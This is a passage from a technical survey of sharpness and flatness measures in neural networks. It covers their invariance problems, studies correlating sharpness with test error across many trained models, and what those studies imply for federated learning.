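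They then trained networks to be sharp by subtracting a multiple of the measure from the training loss. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained this way throughout stayed at around 60% validation accuracy, compared with a best of about 78%. In another run they removed the extra term at epoch 200, after which accuracy recovered with the help of standard regularisation and the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. An image transformer on ImageNet-100 reached about 38% with the term and 43% without it. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary, or at least potentially necessary, for generalisation.

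The softmax shift undermines the claim that the extra term changes only flatness. Opazo shows that each gradient step on this term multiplies the average row of W by

1 + 2ηcs, with s = ‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²)

where η is the learning rate and c is the strength of the term. If 2ηcs is 0.01, the average row grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 steps. This growth changes no prediction directly, but it raises ‖W‖² and so strengthens the push towards uncertain predictions. The same classifier can therefore receive very different training depending on how its weights are stored.

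Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a shift had made B 100 times as large in one of them. After one training step with the extra term, the predictions differed in every pair. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some predicted probabilities differed by at least 0.99. With the centred measure, the predictions in each pair still matched to within rounding error. The hundredfold shift is deliberately extreme, but adjusting the strength of the term can't generally fix the problem when there are three or more classes.

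Longer runs reproduced part of the original result. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the extra term were 10.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones, and gained 11.9 points after the term was removed and the optimiser's settings were changed on a schedule. But grokking requires a network to memorise first and generalise later, and the runs didn't show this consistently. Three of the five runs memorised the training set without a large enough gap in test accuracy, and the other two had the gap without memorising. With the centred measure, one or two runs in five met both conditions, depending on the variant. Opazo concludes that the experiments do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

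Some difficulties would remain even with a better measure. Han and colleagues acknowledge that raising B rewards uncertain predictions, which conflicts with cross-entropy's reward for confident ones. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this conflict rather than from sharpness itself. It is also hard to argue that a quantity is necessary for generalisation if rescaling the output layer can raise or lower it without changing any predicted class. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatness does not substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that relative flatness may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target.

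### Invariant measures in federated learning

The measures differ in which changes they ignore:

| Measure | Rescaling of ReLU layers and units | Same shift of all softmax rows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax, Hessian trace | Changes | Unchanged | Depends on the scale of the weights |
| Adaptive sharpness | Unchanged without the added constant | Changes | Biases need separate treatment |
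| Relative flatness κ | Unchanged, except for single feature units | Unchanged | Falls as the output layer grows |
| Upper bound B | Unchanged, except for single feature units | Changes | Can be far above κ |
| Centred B | Unchanged, except for single feature units | Unchanged | Can be far above κ |
| Fisher-based sharpness | Unchanged in theory | Unchanged in theory | G has no inverse when the network has such symmetries |
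| Quotient flatness | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the quotient includes it | Depends on the chosen metric |

The main federated studies of flatness report few, if any, of the invariant measures. Caldarola and colleagues report λmax and eigenvalue ratios, Lee and Yoon report λmax and the average loss under random weight changes, and Sun and colleagues report λmax and the trace. All of these can change under rescaling. FedASAM and SEAL use adaptive neighbourhoods during training, but the curvature published for FedASAM is the ordinary λmax, and the SEAL study reports no curvature. Other federated papers may well report an invariant measure. Loss-surface plots can also avoid the problem if the plotted directions are scaled to the size of each filter, a technique Kwon and colleagues relate to adaptive sharpness.

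In a 2026 comparison of update coordinators, He and colleagues moved the shared layers by a percentage of the total length of their weight vector. This corrects for multiplying all the weights by the same number, but not for rescaling between layers. In the two-weight network, a move of 0.5% of the total length raises the loss by about 0.00005 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (10, 0.1). The ratio between these increases is larger than the ratio between the λmax values at the two points.

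The omission matters because SAM itself can change the balance between layers. Take the two-weight network close to the curve ab = 1. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps leaves a² − b² almost unchanged. SAM computes its gradient at a point further uphill, and each step then changes a² − b² by approximately

−2ηρ|r′|(a² − b²)/√(a² + b²)

where r′ is the error ab − 1 at the uphill point. The imbalance shrinks, so SAM slowly moves the weights along the curve towards (1, 1). λmax falls from 100 towards 2 while the function stays essentially the same.

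Rescaling could also affect λmax in real federated networks to some extent. At α = 0 on CIFAR-100, λmax was 93.5 for FedAvg and 30.1 for FedASAM, roughly a threefold difference. In the two-weight network, rescaling the weights by a factor of 2.4, from (1, 1) to (2.41, 0.41), is enough to triple λmax. FedASAM was also almost six points more accurate, so the function did change, but we can't tell from λmax how much of the drop came from that change.

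Researchers could check this on saved models with little extra computation. The usual way to find λmax is to multiply the Hessian H by a series of vectors. Finding the largest eigenvalue of T·H·T takes the same number of Hessian-vector products, with scaling by T before and after each one. If this eigenvalue also fell by about two thirds, rescaling between layers could not explain the difference.

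## Studies that compare sharpness with test error across many models

A sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still fail to predict which networks do well on new data. To test this, researchers train many networks and check whether the flatter ones tend to have lower test error. The best-known studies use centralised training.

### Rank correlation and its traps

The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, which compares models two at a time. A pair agrees if the sharper model also has the higher test error (or the larger generalisation gap) and disagrees if it has the lower one:

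τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that sharpness ranks the models perfectly, and a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs agree.

Models that differ in sharpness usually differ in other ways too. Suppose two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 6% and 7%, while two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and test errors of 4% and 5%. Within each training recipe, the flatter network has the lower test error, so τ is 1. Across all four networks, the flatter network has the lower error in two of the six pairs, so τ is −0.33. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A training setting can also create a correlation between sharpness and test error by changing both, even if neither affects the other.

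### From batch size to thousands of small networks

Keskar and colleagues linked large batches to sharp minima and to drops in test accuracy of up to 5%. But batch size affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small batches also take the weights farther from their starting point. Large batches also mean fewer updates, since one pass over 50,000 images takes 100 updates with batches of 500 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments that traced the drop in accuracy to the smaller number of updates and reversed it by adjusting that number. The original comparison therefore can't show that sharpness caused the drop.

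In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in the loss could predict the generalisation gap. Among more than 40 measures, those based on sharpness did best. The strongest was the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that kept training error at or below 10%. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap (Kendall's τ) was 0.484, so the measure and the gap put about 74% of pairs of networks in the same order.

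A high τ over all the models can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would give a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting. The last column of the table shows the result of ranking models by the setting alone, for example by assuming that a larger learning rate generalises better.

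| Setting that varies | Relative sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |

Where sharpness predicted the generalisation gap well, the setting itself predicted it about as well or better, so sharpness may have only tracked the setting. For the optimiser and width, sharpness predicted the gap better than the setting did, though not strongly. Jiang and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information sharpness gives about the gap once any two settings are known. Sharpness scored 0.054, compared with 0.0004 for random numbers and 0.050 for the true gap with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. Sharpness therefore gave some information beyond the two known settings,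 although the other five could still vary.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued against averaging these correlations in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure that ranks models perfectly in nine situations and exactly backwards in a tenth has an average τ of 0.8, which hides the failure. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs and scored each measure by its worst situation. By that score, no measure did better than chance, and each predicted the wrong direction every time under at least one change of settings. Most measures predicted well when the amount of training data changed, but all of them predicted poorly when width or depth changed. The worst-case score is a severe standard, better suited to testing a general theory of generalisation than to choosing between similar models in practice.

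### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the correlation holds for larger, more modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness, mostly letting each weight change by a small fixed share of its size, such as 0.2%. They also computed a version that first divides each network's class scores by their spread, so that a network doesn't look flatter just because it is more confident. The networks in each comparison had the same architecture and training examples.

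The first experiment used 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, wide enough for a correlation with sharpness to show. With normalised scores, the correlation was close to zero. Without normalisation it was negative, and the flattest models tended to have the highest error. The normalised measure clearly separated models trained with dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training, from models trained without them, but the two groups did not differ clearly in test error.

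The next set of models consisted of CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renderings of the same classes, flatter models consistently did worse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness in 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, so no training setting could create a misleading correlation. Their error on ordinary test sentences was very similar, which left little for sharpness to predict. On one set of deliberately tricky sentences, error ranged from about 45% to 95%, but sharpness still did not predict it. No correlation (τ) exceeded 0.04,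 and with 50 models chance alone typically moves τ by about 0.1.

These models differed from the earlier ones in architecture, dataset and how closely they fitted their training data. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, SAM's ρ and two kinds of augmentation. Sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among ResNets with the same augmentation. But across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for the other, much like the four-network example above. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even when they had the same augmentation, and some with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

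The results therefore support neither the strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error rise together, nor the weak one, that the flattest models generalise well. They are consistent with a narrower claim about ResNets trained with the same recipe.

### The learning rate and the choice of measure

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the learning rate. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, higher learning rates led to lower adaptive sharpness, especially among models trained with the same recipe. If a higher rate also lowers test error, as it often does when ResNets are trained from scratch, flatness correlates with lower test error. In fine-tuning, a high rate can destroy useful pretrained features. The CLIP models fine-tuned with higher rates were flatter but did worse on shifted data, so the correlation reversed.

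Learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD. The results of a study that varies all four may therefore reflect one underlying trend rather than four independent confirmations. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, where sharpness predicted the effect of the learning rate about as well as the learning rate itself did.

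Even without this problem, researchers would need to know which kind of sharpness to measure. The same paper illustrates this with a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input x_i by u_i v_i and adds the results. It is a linear model with coefficients β_i = u_i v_i. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, and leaving out constant factors, the loss has curvature v_i² with respect to u_i and u_i² with respect to v_i. To remove the dependence on scale, let u_i change in proportion to √(|u_i|/|v_i|) and v_i in proportion to √(|v_i|/|u_i|). The first curvature becomes

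v_i² · |u_i|/|v_i| = |u_i v_i| = |β_i|

and so does the second. Average-case sharpness adds up the |β_i|, while worst-case sharpness takes the largest.

Whether average-case or worst-case sharpness favours the right kind of solution depends on the dataset. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients (3, 0, 0) and the other with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The first is flatter on average because its coefficients have a smaller sum (3 against 4.5), while the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is smaller (1.5 against 3). The average-case measure therefore favours the right kind of solution if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure does if all inputs matter about equally. In 200 networks trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, even the appropriate measure, average-case sharpness, had a rank correlation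 (τ) of only about 0.8 with test loss.

### Flat models that fail

Most of these correlations fail because sharp models sometimes generalise well. Wen and colleagues describe the opposite case, a small network that is as flat as possible but only memorises its training set.

Their proof that the flattest networks without bias terms do generalise relies on these networks having small weights, measured by the product of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Small weights limit how complicated the network's function can be. Training this kind of network with ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights directly, also gave perfect generalisation, and sharpness fell during training. Sharpness and test error would be correlated across such runs, but the size of the weights could explain both.

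In the network with simplified layer normalisation, SAM's solutions generalised, but some equally flat solutions did not. A correlation study of only SAM's solutions would miss the ones that did not generalise, because it can sample only the models that training reaches.

### Regularised models that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, matched their runs more closely. For each of ten random seeds, they trained a ResNet-18 with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM, starting from the same weights and using the same data order. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, where a low relative flatness means a flat minimum. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported accuracy gap.

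| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 98% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate. The five methods ranked in the same order on the Fisher–Rao norm, another measure designed to ignore rescaling between layers. On CIFAR-100, augmentation with SAM again gave the best accuracy (70.5%, against 53.0% without regularisation) and by far the highest relative flatness, a measure whose higher values indicate sharper minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned, and that a good solution to a hard task may need to be sharp.

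They support this view with a small classification task whose two classes are rings of points. Both measures rose as they moved the rings closer together, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. Sharpness can therefore differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

Confidence may explain much of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness falls as predictions become more certain, and the unregularised networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001, which means they typically gave the correct class a probability of 0.9999. In the two-class case from the last section, lowering that probability to 0.9997 more than doubles relative flatness, and lowering it to 0.99 multiplies it by about 25. Augmentation makes training images harder to fit, so it probably makes predictions less certain. Jiang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by stopping all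 runs at the same training loss.

A ResNet-18 that memorised random labels had a relative flatness of 47.1, about one sixtieth of the value for the augmented networks with 88.6% test accuracy. The measure depends on how certain the predictions are, but not on whether they are correct. This is strong evidence against using relative flatness to rank models from different training procedures, though it doesn't show that sharper minima are better.

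There were exceptions. SAM with a very small ρ of 0.0025 gave networks that were flatter than the unregularised ones (relative flatness of 22.3 against 34.6, where lower values mean flatter) and slightly more accurate. At ρ = 0.5, relative flatness was above 4,000, but test accuracy fell to 62.9%. Weight decay alone made the CIFAR-100 networks sharper and slightly less accurate.

### New measures with stronger correlations

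Other recent papers report that a better measure restores the correlation. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) derived a measure related to relative flatness for the last layer of a convolutional network. They can compute it exactly, without estimating the Hessian. They trained 84 versions of a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The Spearman rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap was 0.76, but a straight-line fit explained only 34% of the variation in the gap.

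The result did not carry over well to other architectures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. The formula also includes the product of each class's weights with themselves but omits the products between classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes the measure but not the predictions, the same defect Opazo found in an earlier bound.

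Their augmentation experiment repeats the pattern from Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNets. Each row covers 20 runs:

| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Flatness measure | Spearman correlation within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 82.1% | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

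Within each recipe, flatter networks had smaller gaps. Between recipes, the flattest networks had the largest gap.

Taleghani and colleagues also propose to stop training when the measure stabilises. The measure never stabilised within the limit of 100 epochs, so in practice they compared 100 epochs of training with about 40 under the usual stopping rule. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.6%, but longer training is a simpler explanation than flatness.

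*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure has higher rank correlations than older measures on several tasks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The measure has an adjustable parameter, and the comparison uses whichever value gave the highest correlation, which makes the measure look better than it would on new models.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combine sharpness with a second quantity, such as the size of the weights. They compare pairs of models in which one model is lower on both quantities. That model should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which it doesn't. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. The rate depended heavily on the distance over which they measured sharpness. For ResNet-18s without batch normalisation, combining weight size with the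 trace of the scaled Hessian gave a rate of 49.5%. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss under large random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size, cut the rate to 3.4%.

Replacing weight size with the size of the network's class scores also lowered this second measure's contradiction rate from 29.9% to 2.1% in a pool of four architectures. But no combination did well for a WideResNet without normalisation, where the lowest rate was 27.7%.

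The size of the class scores may predict the gap for a trivial reason. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and large scores can widen this gap without changing test error. For example, if a network prefers the wrong one of two classes by a score difference of 2, its loss on that example is 2.13. Doubling all the scores raises the loss to 4.02, but the predicted class stays the same.

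Cheng and colleagues point out that weight decay often improves a model, although the size of the weights does not always predict the generalisation gap reliably. In their experiments, it predicted the gap poorly across architectures. Similarly, SAM could improve a model even if sharpness is not a reliable predictor of the gap.

### Transfer to federated learning

Federated studies of flatness mostly use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with small convolutional networks or ResNet-18s. The strongest positive correlations between sharpness and test error come from similar settings, so the poor correlations for large transformers don't directly contradict the federated findings.

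Federated training often does not meet two conditions behind those correlations, though. First, the positive results came from networks that had nearly fitted their training data. Jiang and colleagues discarded any network that did not reach a loss of 0.01, and Andriushchenko and colleagues discarded any CIFAR-10 network with more than 1% training error. Many federated models trained on heterogeneous data would miss both thresholds. Second, the correlations were most reliable among networks trained with the same recipe, while federated papers compare methods that differ in momentum, drift correction, learning-rate schedule and the number of gradients per step.

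Federated learning papers also tend to compare too few methods for a reliable rank correlation. For the seven methods that Caldarola and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 with five clients per round, τ between λmax and test error is 0.43 with one class per client and 0.62 with nearly identical clients. If the two quantities were unrelated, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 with seven models and 0.07 with 84.

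Pooling the two data splits weakens the relationship. Every model trained on nearly identical clients was more accurate than every model trained on one-class clients, but the more accurate model was flatter in only 25 of the 49 pairs that compare the two groups, about what chance would give. Over all 14 models, τ is 0.25. Here λmax gives some indication of which method did better on a given split but not of the effect of heterogeneity, just as sharpness in the centralised studies tracked test error within a training recipe but not across recipes.

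λmax may also be the wrong quantity to report, since it describes only infinitesimal changes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sharpness over larger distances usually predicted the gap better. Lee and Yoon's average loss under random weight changes is closer to that, although it would need the unperturbed loss subtracted to measure the rise.

The case for flatness is weakest when clients fine-tune a pretrained model, as is now common. The CLIP results suggest that flatter fine-tuned models may do worse on data that differ from the training set, and a new client is likely to bring such data. But these results come from centralised fine-tuning on one dataset, and the learning rate was probably their main cause. Liu and colleagues trained pretrained transformers federatedly but compared only accuracies, which can't show how sharpness relates to error.

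A federated version of these studies would need a few hundred shared models for each data split. Researchers could vary the learning rates, number of local steps, clients per round and ρ over several seeds, and save each model when it reaches a fixed training loss on the combined data. They could then compute adaptive sharpness on those data at several distances and report τ separately for each method and split. If sharpness still predicted test error among models with the same learning rate and similar client drift, it would provide information beyond the training settings.
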